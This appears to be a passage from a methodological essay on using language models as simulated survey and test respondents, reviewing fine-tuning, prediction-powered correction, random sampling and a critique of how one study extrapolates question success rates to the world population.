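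Most of the benefit doesn't require the full two-hour interview. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviews and survey answers together gave no improvement in the economic games, where the simulated players stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most money. Of the study's tasks, the games are the most like a test with a best answer, so this result suggests that models may also struggle to simulate wrong answers.

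The method can't cover people who haven't been interviewed. Even with demographic quotas, only 2.3% of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

### Training on human answers

Researchers can also fine-tune the model. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their best model's predictions aligned 36% better with the distribution of human responses than the original model's did. This result is the strongest argument for fine-tuning because it shows that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

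Correcting a model's output without retraining it can take far less data. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models' answer distributions with those in three surveys, then fitted a simple regression to predict the human percentages from the models'. The regression improved alignment by 16.3% on average, and one to ten human distributions could be enough to fit it. Adding demographic descriptions to the prompt did not help consistently.

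The two ways of asking a model also gave different results here. With demographic prompts, the main models scored 64% for alignment when they picked an option repeatedly and 81% when they stated the whole distribution. After correction, the scores were 85% and 86%. Acquaye and colleagues found the opposite for the difficulty of school mathematics, where simulated classrooms did better than direct questions. Neither method is therefore best for every task.

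Specialised training doesn't always beat a strong general model. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) was trained on surveys, without interviews or individual records. On held-out questions from surveys of a kind it had trained on, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gives an error of 5.6%, about one percentage point worse. On new questions, the simulator's error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in its prompt.

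### Simulated populations as a service

Several companies now sell simulated respondents. Park and two co-authors founded one of them, Simile, after the study's initial analyses. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, from October 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht, a sceptic, wrote of "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers".

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) offers a free alternative, a platform with 35,000 life stories that a pretrained model wrote in reply to interview questions. Another model query estimates the demographics of each invented person. The user chooses a target population and a questionnaire, and the platform selects suitable characters, who answer the questions one after another.

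Yu and colleagues tested life-story prompts on three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, using a small Llama model. The distance between simulated and real answers was 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for prompts that only list demographics and 0.06 to 0.09 for a human reference. The life stories helped, but the distance was still roughly two to three times the human one.

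### What the defenders claim

Most defenders want simulations to help with human studies, and few propose replacing those studies. Argyle and colleagues suggest using silicon samples to test question wordings, choose measures and plan analyses before paying for participants. One of their simulated studies cost $29. Yu and colleagues say their platform does not replace human studies, and Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that simulated observations can or should replace them.

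Argyle and colleagues go further in one respect, saying that researchers can use models "prior to or in the absence of human data". This would cover questions that were left out of a survey and groups that are hard to recruit. But they say researchers must first establish algorithmic fidelity for that model and subject. Doing so takes human data, which is scarcest for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

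van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine predictions with human results. In the simplest kind of estimator, a model predicts the result for a large number $N$ of people, and researchers test a random $n$ of them to measure its average error:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

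Here $f$ is the model's prediction for a person and $y$ is that person's real result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the model predicts that 45% of 10,000 people will solve an item. For 200 people who take the test, it predicts 50%, but only 38% succeed. The model overpredicted by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 45 − 12 = 33%. A bad model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, and a good model reduces the number of people who have to take the test. The correction works only if the 200 are a random sample of the target population, so results from American volunteers can't correct an estimate for the whole world.

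### New questions and new populations

Nearly all the successes above involve predicting how a population will respond to a new question when it has already answered many others. Americans, for example, had answered thousands of survey questions before GPT-4 predicted their reactions to another message.

Models can do this even when the subject is new. Kozlowski and colleagues asked GPT-3 about COVID-19 policies. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), it reproduced the differences between Republicans and Democrats in 84% of cases. Its training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic, but included plenty about how the parties differ over government, business and personal freedom.

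Predicting individuals is harder, even within a measured population. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the demographics of Taiwanese voters, their answers to 28 questions and the distribution of answers in the population, then had the models predict each voter's answers to 14 other questions. The best model got 52.1% right, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, an older statistical method, got 58.3% right after training on about 960 voters from the same survey. On the question about Taiwan's independence or unification with China, the models averaged 23% and the random forest got 56%.

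Romero and colleagues have the opposite problem. Thousands of people have answered many of their test questions, but they have no results for the world population. The world is made up of smaller populations, though, and a model's training data may cover their schooling, literacy and exam results. A defender can reasonably say that the model is combining partial evidence, as a well-informed expert would. Still, Ku and colleagues note that Anthis and colleagues, who favour simulation, regard generalising beyond the training data as the most fundamental barrier to it.

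A researcher could test this, for example, by giving a model the Singaporean and American results on the flour question and asking it to predict Ghana's. An answer near 6% would be encouraging, unless the model's training data included the TIMSS booklet, which is publicly available.

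## The case for requiring people from the target population

If a model given the Singaporean and American results answered 6% for Ghana, it would have made a good prediction. Researchers got the 6% in the TIMSS booklet by giving the question to Ghanaian eighth-graders and marking their answers, so that figure is an observation. Those who would require people from the target population regard this difference as decisive, because only observations of a population's members can show whether a prediction about them was right.

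The argument holds even if models are good forecasters. Suppose a model had come within three points of the truth on every question anyone had checked. A researcher who used it for an unmeasured population still couldn't tell from its output whether this estimate was 20 points off. Agreement among several models wouldn't rule out such an error, since they learned from much the same text and could share a mistake.

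### What a random sample provides

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The chances needn't be equal. If a survey selects one in 1,000 city dwellers and one in 10,000 villagers, each villager's answer simply counts ten times as much. Because chance alone decides who is in the sample, the researcher can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. When everyone has the same chance, the typical error is

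$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the population's true success rate and $n$ is the number of people tested. If 30% of a population can solve an item, about 95 in every 100 samples of 100 people will give a figure between 21% and 39%. With 1,000 people the range is 27% to 33%, and with 10,000 it is 29% to 31%.

The number of people needed to estimate a success rate hardly depends on the size of the population. A thousand people drawn at random from all eight billion would give about as precise an estimate for the world as a thousand drawn at random from one city would give for that city. Reaching them is the hard part, because everyone, including a herder in Chad, must have a known chance of being in the sample, and somebody has to go to those selected and give the test.

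Testing a random sample also doesn't require a theory of why people fail. Romero and colleagues prompt a model to weigh forgetting, schooling, health and cognitive decline. A random sample will include roughly the same proportion of people who have forgotten their algebra as the population does, so nobody has to guess it.

Real samples fall short of this ideal because some people refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who agree. Random sampling is also impractical for measuring very rare abilities. At level 5 of the ADeLe scales, where 0.0032% of people should succeed, a random sample of a million people would include about 32 who could solve the question. Researchers could deliberately sample specialists at higher, known rates if they knew where to find them. Otherwise, requiring direct observation would make it nearly impossible to produce any estimate at the top of the scales.

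### Precise and wrong

Now suppose the true rate is 30%, but a model's simulated respondents tend to succeed 38% of the time. After 10,000 calls to the model, the usual 95% interval runs from about 37% to 39%. That interval describes the model's behaviour accurately and misses the population by seven points. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$(p_m - p)^2 + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{k}$$

Here $p_m$ is the rate the model's answers tend towards, $p$ is the true rate and $k$ is the number of calls. More calls shrink the second part but leave the eight-point bias in the first part unchanged. A random sample of just 33 real people would also have a typical error of eight points, but testing more people would reduce it.

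Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) quantify this comparison in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* Their opening example is a school that wants to know what share of its students can answer a new question. The true share is 40%, but the model's simulated students succeed 60% of the time. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated students, and with about 18 or more it is so narrow that it excludes the true share.

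To choose how many simulated students to use, the researchers take similar questions that real students have already answered. They check how often the interval from $k$ simulated students misses the real result, and choose the largest $k$ for which misses stay rare. After an adjustment, that number estimates how many real people would provide as much information as the model.

Huang and colleagues tried this with eight models on 385 American opinion questions and 412 mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform. The intervals missed about as often as intended or less, and the models' worth varied widely by model and subject. This is a good way to find out how far to trust a simulation, but it requires earlier questions that the same population has answered, and nobody has those for the world population.

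### Why success elsewhere is not enough

Most studies of simulated respondents compare a model with people where human results exist, then rely on the model where they don't. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), Hullman, Broska and colleagues argue that this approach can help researchers explore ideas but can't support firm conclusions. They draw on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues, which shows what must be true for simulated answers to replace human ones.

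The questions used for the check must not appear in the model's training data, or the model may do better on them than it will on new ones. Researchers rarely test for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. Only one of those studies used new scenarios.

The model's errors must also be unrelated to anything that matters in the analysis, which is much harder to establish. Suppose a model's estimates are five points too high for people with little schooling and five points too low for everyone else. In a test population split evenly between the two groups, the errors cancel and the model appears accurate overall. In a population where 80% have little schooling, its overall estimate is three points too high. If people with little schooling succeed less often, the model also understates the gap between the groups by ten points in both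 populations.

High accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis based on those labels could be off by roughly 30%, with 95% intervals that contained the truth only about 40% of the time.

A researcher would need human answers from the target population to show that a model's errors are harmless there, and with enough of those answers the simulation would be unnecessary. A defender can reply that all science extrapolates, and that a forecaster who has been right in many different places deserves some trust in the next one. That is reasonable, but it justifies only a forecast with a wide margin of error, whereas Romero and colleagues use the models' percentages in their scales as if they were measurements.

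### Stretching a human sample

As a middle position, researchers can test some people from the target population and use a model to get more out of their answers. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. It relies on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

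The simplest version is the correction described earlier: take the model's average prediction for a large number $N$ of untested people and subtract its average overestimate for the $n$ people who took the test. For the untested people, the researcher needs only background facts such as age and schooling. A more flexible version starts from the people and gives the model an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

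$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the success rate of the tested people, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average prediction for those people, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average prediction for the others. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the simple version with its terms reordered.

In the earlier example, 38% of 200 tested people succeeded, while the model predicted 50% for them and 45% for 10,000 others. The five-point difference suggests that the 200 happened to be a little stronger than the population as a whole, so the estimate should be lower than 38%. It falls to 33% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 35.5% with $\lambda = 0.5$. The model's 12-point overestimate does not bias the result, because it affects both averages equally and cancels out.

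The best weight depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual results. With that weight and a very large $N$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The predictions account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation between people. The researcher knows the average prediction for the population almost exactly, and so can correct for bad luck in that share of the sampling. The rest of the variation comes from things the model can't predict about people, and only testing more people will average it out. The $n$ tested people are therefore worth at most

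$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

Adding a model's predictions to data from 200 people gives an effective sample size of 220 if the predictions correlate with individuals' actual performance at 0.3, 267 at 0.5, 392 at 0.7 and about 1,050 at 0.9. A model has to predict individuals very well before it can replace most of a sample.

This correlation is between different people's results on one question, so it has little to do with the high correlations that Romero and colleagues report across questions. A direct estimate can't distinguish one member of a group from another, because it gives the same figure for everyone in the group.

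Even knowing each demographic group's exact success rate wouldn't help much. Suppose half of a population are graduates, and 70% of graduates can solve an item, compared with 30% of non-graduates. If a model predicted both rates exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.4 with individual results, because most of the variation is within the groups. Combining those predictions with results from 200 people would give an estimate about as precise as testing 238 people without the model.

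The same arithmetic can work across questions. A researcher could give a representative sample 50 randomly chosen questions from the 401 in ReliabilityBench, have a model estimate the success rate on all 401, and use the 50 measured rates to correct the overall average. Correlations are higher here, since questions that are easy for one group tend to be easy for others. This would give a sound average for the whole set, although the estimates for single questions would remain uncertain.

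### How much the predictions have added

The gains in practice have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and his co-authors combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The predictions raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

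In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 real respondents for each of three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated the rest in four ways, two of which involved fine-tuning. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. A crude baseline was off by 24%. It used people's answers from an earlier day for the diet question and random answers for the other two.

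After correction with the best weight, the average miss was only 3% to 5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 people's data. The weight on the model's predictions averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, and in the best case the predictions improved precision as much as adding 14 more people would have. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the predictions their full weight, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone. The models were small, such as GPT-4o mini, so stronger models may do better.

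A correction for the whole population can also worsen the estimate for a subgroup. On the diet question, the correction reduced the error in six of the seven subgroups that Krsteski and colleagues list but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. Anyone who wants separate figures for different groups needs to check the model against real people from each group.

Researchers can get by with somewhat fewer human answers if they choose carefully which questions to put to people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) assigns more human answers to questions on which the model's errors are hard to correct. In two American datasets, this method needed 10% or 11% fewer human answers than an ordinary survey to reach the same precision. Even if the researchers had known exactly which questions had the hardest errors to correct, the reductions would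 have been only 14.5% and 17.1%.

Researchers still need to pay for people even when predictions are good. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, plan an experiment with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Their invented data make the model's predictions unusually good. The best plan still spends 97% of the money on people, testing 970 instead of 1,000 and using the remaining $150 for predictions. In this example, that small change makes the result about as precise as testing 1,900 people would.

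Hullman and colleagues doubt that using a language model is always worth the effort. A researcher needs enough human answers to measure the model's bias reliably, and those answers may be enough to complete the study without the model. Better models will help only up to a point, because people are hard to predict and often answer the same question differently on different days.

If the people tested aren't a random sample of the target population, reweighting can sometimes make up for it. Reweighting can fix a sample with too few 50-year-olds, but not one with none, such as PISA, which tests only 15-year-olds. Errors measured on PISA students therefore can't be used to correct an estimate for the whole world population, which includes adults.

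### Better human baselines

AI evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a population they can sample and describing it properly. The 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which includes a reporting checklist, criticises small convenience samples. According to Romero and colleagues, it also found that evaluators often give people and models different sets of questions and leave out the uncertainty in the human score. That uncertainty can be large. Even if all 189 participants in ReliabilityBench had been a random sample and had answered every question, a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of seven percentage points.

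Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, a developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI system's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement. A developer that used a language model to estimate the world's success rate could describe the focal group in detail, but would have no participants to report for the rest of the world.

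In Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, Burnell and colleagues go further and propose collecting new data. They want people to take the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The tasks should be private, so that systems can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

The definition limits the sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because many real-world tasks require knowledge that people acquire in adulthood and through schooling. This excludes a large part of humanity, so beating the median person in such a sample is not the same as beating the median human. The definition also leaves open which countries the adults should come from. But researchers could recruit and test the people it describes, and readers would know whom the system had outperformed.

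Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. For their most demanding comparison, they use the 99th percentile instead of the best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Only about ten people in a sample of 1,000 would score above the 99th percentile, so a strong claim about exceptional people needs a sample that is large as well as representative.

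### Linking tests that different people took

Test designers can also carry results from one group to another without a language model, by linking two tests that have something in common. Romero and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their method.

The common element can be a set of questions. Suppose groups A and B take different tests that share ten questions, and an analyst uses the one-parameter model to estimate each question's difficulty relative to the average ability of the group that took it. If the shared questions are on average 0.7 units harder for group B than for group A, the analyst concludes that group B's average ability is 0.7 units lower. Subtracting 0.7 from the difficulties on B's test puts all the questions on A's scale.

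The analyst can then estimate how group A would do on a question that only group B has seen. If an average member of B has a 50% chance of solving it, an average member of A should have a chance of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.7}} \approx 67\%$$

When two tests share no questions, countries that took both can link them. Suppose those countries average 480 on the first test and 510 on the second, with standard deviations of 40 and 50. A country that took only the second test and scored 460 is one standard deviation below the average, which corresponds to 440 on the first. This gives the country's overall score, but not its success rate on a particular question.

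Linking is still extrapolation, and it can be badly wrong when groups find different questions difficult. American eighth-graders would appear about 1.7 units ahead of Egyptian ones if the flour question were the only shared item, but about 0.9 units behind if the only shared item were the bare fraction sum. Using many shared questions reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

Unlike a model's estimate, a linked score rests on an assumption that anyone can see and test. An analyst can leave out a shared question or country, repeat the calculation and see how much the result changes. Like every method based on observation, however, linking is limited to the groups that were tested. It can compare pupils in countries that took one test with pupils in countries that took another, but it can't estimate how adults who took neither would perform.

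### Eighth-graders as a reference point

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rejected extrapolating to the world population as too fragile, and its work shows that an evaluator can do a lot with measured results alone. The Lab didn't have individual pupils' answers, so it used an imaginary eighth-grader who solves only the TIMSS questions that at least 20% of real pupils solved.

To score this pupil on an ability, the Lab fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the demand level rises. The score is roughly the level at which that chance drops to 50%. Because 183 questions were too few for 18 separate scales, the Lab combined the scales into ten groups. Two groups still had too few questions to produce a result, and the result for a third was too fragile to use.

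This imaginary pupil is probably better than someone roughly in the top fifth, which is how the Lab describes them. When 20% of pupils solve a question, some of them are weaker pupils who were lucky or knew that topic, so some of the top fifth must have failed it, whereas the imaginary pupil solves every such question. Guessing raises the standard further, because if everyone guessed on a four-option question, about 25% would get it right and it would count as solved. The Lab's finding that language models had overtaken this pupil by mid-2024 is therefore more secure than that description of the pupil suggests.

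The demand levels still come from a language model, so this reference point depends partly on model judgement. The Lab hopes to add older and more skilled groups, including people in particular jobs, which would be more useful for judging the risk of unemployment. Each new group would need its own test-takers, but together they could cover much of the adult range without anyone having to estimate what the whole world can do.

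## Does the extrapolation improve on the figure it starts from?

A model that extrapolates from one group to another takes the success rate measured in the first group and adjusts it to estimate the rate in the second. This helps only if the estimate is closer to the second group's true rate than the original figure was. Nobody can check this for the world population, so Romero and colleagues checked it within their datasets, where they knew the true rates.

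### Predicting the whole from a part

Romero and colleagues divided the people who took a test into subgroups, such as younger and older people, men and women, or the pupils of one country. For each question, they gave the model one subgroup's success rate and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who had attempted the question. The rest of the prompt resembled the one for the world population and included the correct answer to the question. They reason that a model that recovers these known rates is making the right kind of demographic adjustment, which should increase confidence in its estimates for the world.

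The subgroup stays in the whole, which makes the task easier than it sounds. If a subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the test-takers and succeeds at rate $f$, while everyone else succeeds at rate $o$, the overall rate is

$$p = wf + (1-w)\,o \quad\text{so}\quad |f-p| = (1-w)\,|f-o|$$

Suppose three-quarters of the test-takers are American, and 60% of the Americans succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The overall rate is 55%. Using the American rate as the estimate of the overall rate is off by only five points, although the two groups are 20 points apart. Counting the Americans in the overall rate can also make a model's errors look smaller. An estimate of 52% would be just three points off, but it implies that 28% of the non-Americans succeeded, which is 12 points too low.

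In TIMSS, one country is a small part of the international average, so the overlap hardly matters. It could matter a lot in ICAR, where most of the main sample lived in the United States and 66% were female. Romero and colleagues don't name the seven ICAR subgroups in their baseline, so it's hard to say how much the overlap helped.

### The unchanged rate as a competitor

The baseline prediction is the subgroup's rate, unchanged. The table compares this baseline with the five models by mean absolute error, in percentage points, and Pearson's correlation with the true rates.

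| Estimate | ICAR error | ICAR $r$ | PISA error | PISA $r$ | TIMSS error | TIMSS $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rate | 6.8 | 0.95 | not reported | not reported | 12.9 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 3.0 | 0.98 | 8.7 | 0.83 | 12.4 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 11.2 | 0.78 | 16.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.96 | 11.1 | 0.79 | 15.4 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 4.3 | 0.92 | 11.1 | 0.76 | 12.1 | 0.71 |
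| Grok 3 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.82 | 15.4 | 0.53 |

On ICAR, all five models had a smaller average error than the unchanged rate, and GPT-5 Chat's error was less than half as large. But DeepSeek v3.1 made some large errors, so its root mean squared error was 8.5 points, only slightly below the 8.6 points for the unchanged rate.

On TIMSS, the models improve on the baseline only slightly or not at all. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5 Chat have errors less than one point below the baseline's. GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Grok 3 have errors 2.5 to 3.5 points above it, so a researcher would apparently have done better using the baseline instead of any of these three. All five models have lower correlations than the baseline.

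The PISA results don't include the error of the unchanged rate, so they don't show whether extrapolation improves on it. Every model does better than the unchanged rate if that rate misses by about 13 points, as it does on TIMSS, but worse if it misses by about seven, as on ICAR. There is no validation for UK Biobank or for ReliabilityBench, which has no information about individual participants.

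Romero and colleagues call extrapolation on ICAR "highly reliable" and expect better technology to close the gap on TIMSS. They present the unchanged rates as evidence that subgroups resemble the whole, but don't discuss the implications of most of their models doing worse than those rates on TIMSS.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The baselines and the model results don't clearly cover the same cases. The ICAR baseline covers 232 pairs of subgroup and question, an average of 33 questions for each of seven subgroups, although the study says it uses only 25 ICAR questions. Each model made about 3,100 ICAR predictions, but every pair came in 27 wordings, so these probably cover only about 116 pairs. The models' advantage on ICAR is large enough that it may well hold in a matched comparison, but nobody has published one.

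The baseline and the predictions seem to match more closely for TIMSS. The baseline covers 87 countries with an average of 55 cases each, or about 4,800 in total, and each model made about 4,700 predictions. However, Romero and colleagues say their TIMSS questions are distributed across 30 countries, and they don't explain the difference. Gaps of less than one point in either direction are therefore best treated as ties.

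The correlations are harder to compare than the errors. The baseline's 0.83 is an average of separate correlations, one for each country, while each model's figure appears to pool the predictions from all countries. Pooling can lower a correlation considerably. Suppose the international averages have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and one country scores 20 points above the average on every question while another scores 20 points below. Each country's rates correlate perfectly with the averages, but the pooled correlation is only 0.71. Pooling could therefore explain part of the models' apparent deficit on TIMSS.

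### Countries where the ranking collapses

Romero and colleagues also report correlations for separate groups of countries, which are more directly comparable with the baseline. They grouped the TIMSS countries by how well the models had done on them, using K-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar values.

One group consists mostly of Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and the correlation there is about 0.59. In the other group, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation is about 0.02, so the models' estimates contain practically no information about which questions are easier. The average errors don't show this difference, because they are similar in the two groups, at 13.8 and 15.1 points.

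Even 0.59 is well below 0.83, the average correlation for unchanged rates across all countries. And 0.02 is very odd for a model that has the country's own success rate in its prompt. On the twelve items from the TIMSS booklet examined earlier, Singapore's unchanged rates had a correlation of 0.81 with the international averages, so a model that just repeated the rate in its prompt should have had a correlation well above zero. Either the models' adjustments removed most of the information in the original rates, or something went wrong in the analysis.

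Romero and colleagues argue that this pattern proves the method is "not randomly brittle", because it works for populations close to the model's training data and degrades predictably with cultural distance. They suggest that the models are wrong about the order in which Singapore, Korea and Finland teach topics. A predictable failure would be more useful than a random one, since researchers would know where to distrust the estimates.

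But the algorithm sorted countries by the models' performance, so it was bound to produce one better group and one worse group. Romero and colleagues then explained the worse group by cultural distance, which they had not measured separately. That group includes both Finland and Egypt, which don't have much in common. Testing the explanation would mean using an independent measure of cultural distance to predict which countries the models will get wrong, before looking at the results.

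The favourable interpretation also doesn't help much with the world population. The five countries named in the better group contain only about 5% of the world's people and already have plenty of test data. Researchers need the extrapolation more in countries outside that group. Romero and colleagues acknowledge the danger that supposedly universal scales will treat particular cultural or educational norms as the standard for difficulty.

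### Why question-by-question adjustment is hard

A subgroup's rates may differ from the whole group's by a similar amount on every question, or by an amount that varies from question to question. Correcting for a consistent gap doesn't require a language model. If a researcher knows both groups' results on ten questions and one group is about seven points ahead, subtracting seven points from its other results will remove most of the error in using them to estimate the other group's.

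This fixed shift would be a harder baseline to beat than the unchanged rate, and Romero and colleagues don't report it. On ICAR, it might account for much of what the models achieved. But GPT-5 Chat's correlation of 0.98 suggests that it also put the questions in a slightly better order, and a fixed shift can't change the order within a group.

When the prompt contains no human results, adding a constant to a model's difficulty estimates can make them much more accurate. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with official difficulties calculated from students' answers. All ten models underestimated difficulty by a fairly constant amount. Adding a constant to the ratings from OpenAI's o3 reduced their root mean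 squared error from about 3.5 points to 1.8.

Even with its best prompt, no model was more accurate than simply giving every question the average difficulty. That method had an error of 1.19, compared with 1.40 for the most accurate model. It has an advantage because it uses the true average, but it can't rank questions at all, whereas the models had rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.37. A method can have a reasonable average error while showing very little about which questions are hard, as also happened in the worse group of TIMSS countries.

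Brant and colleagues then told four of the models that the students came from one of seven countries, including Finland, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic. The average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points between countries. Only Llama 3's shifts were clearly related to the countries' PISA reading ranks. If rank 1 means the best readers, as it usually does, Llama 3 got the direction wrong and rated questions as easier for students in countries with weaker readers.

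The reason to use a language model is that some differences between groups vary by question. For example, Egypt and the United States rank in opposite orders on the flour question and the fraction sum. Test designers call it differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried to predict DIF from the wording of questions. They fine-tuned several language models on data from 42,180 mathematics and English questions written for American state tests in grades 3 to 11. Across eight pairs of groups, the predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF.

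Maeda and Lu trained their models on real DIF results, whereas Romero and colleagues prompted models that had no such training. Maeda and Lu's models were also smaller and of an older type that analyses text without generating it, and the groups they compared were all within American schools. Differences between national curricula might be larger and easier to predict. But Maeda and Lu could explain at most a third of the variation with tens of thousands of questions, so it is not surprising that models without this training often adjusted TIMSS questions in the wrong way.

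### Models that disagree about the world

Romero and colleagues call the step from a tested sample to the whole world "calibration". They again report errors and correlations for each model, but these can't measure the accuracy of the world estimates, because no measured world success rates exist. Based on the graph captions, the errors and correlations appear to come from comparing each model's estimate for the world with the success rate of the people who took the test.

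On this reading, a model that copied the tested sample's rate would have no error and a perfect correlation. Romero and colleagues say that only DeepSeek v3.1 retains good accuracy on TIMSS, where its average "error" is 8.8 points. That figure means DeepSeek v3.1 predicts that the world's population would do about as well as schoolchildren, which may or may not be true.

The figures are informative about something else, namely how much the models disagree. Suppose one model's estimates are on average nine points from the measured rates and another's are on average 45 points from the same rates. The two sets of estimates can't be close to each other. In symbols, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' estimates for question $i$ and $o_i$ is the measured rate, then

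$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i - b_i| \;\ge\; \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i - o_i| - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |b_i - o_i|\,\right|$$

The table shows each model's average distance from the measured rates, in percentage points. The last row is the largest distance minus the smallest, and the two models with those distances must differ from each other by at least that much on average.

| Model | ICAR | PISA | UK Biobank | TIMSS |
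|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 8.8 |
| Llama 4 | 16.8 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 17.3 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| Grok 3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
| Minimum disagreement | 17 | 20 | 23 | 36 |

The real disagreements may be larger, since one model could raise a rate that another lowers. The calculation assumes that the models answered the same questions, and the prediction counts are consistent with this for all four datasets. On ReliabilityBench, however, GPT-4.1 has about 10,900 predictions and the other models about 8,100 each, so GPT-4.1's much higher correlation there may come partly from a different set of questions.

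A disagreement of 36 points between models can move a question by most of a level on the scales. Suppose half of the TIMSS pupils solved a question. If DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4.1 each lowered this rate by their average distance, their estimates of the share of the world that could solve it would be 41% and 5.5%. Using the conversion with a base of 10, the question's empirical difficulty would be 0.89 with DeepSeek v3.1 and 1.76 with GPT-4.1.

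Part of the TIMSS result may have a simpler explanation. Four models from three companies were all between 43 and 45 points from the measured rates, although their correlations with those rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.44. This could happen if all four predicted that almost nobody in the world would solve the questions, or if the software misread their answers, for example by treating a proportion as a percentage. The published results don't show which happened, and there are only 57 TIMSS predictions per model. But the models also disagree by at least 17 to 23 points on the other three datasets, which have hundreds of predictions or more per model.

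### From tested people to untested adults

Good validation results don't show which of these models to believe. DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3 both have a validation error of 4.3 points on ICAR, but their world estimates for ICAR questions differ by at least 17 points on average. On PISA, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4.1 both have a validation error of 11.1 points, but their world estimates differ by at least 20. In each pair, at least one model's world estimates must be off by at least half that difference on average, which is 8.5 points on ICAR and 10 on PISA.

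The earlier test was a different and smaller problem. On ICAR, the unchanged rate was already within seven points of the right answer on average, while the models move it by 17 to 34 points when extrapolating to the world population. All the TIMSS pupils were in school, and those taking the same test were in the same grade. Going from one country's pupils to the international average requires some idea of how curricula and school quality differ, but not an estimate of how much algebra people forget by age 50 or how someone who left school at ten would handle a written test.

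If forgetting and missing schooling affect every question by a similar amount, a model could rank the questions well and still misjudge the overall level of performance. If they affect some questions more than others, it could get the ranking wrong too. Validation on schoolchildren can't detect either mistake, because the model is then used on a different population.

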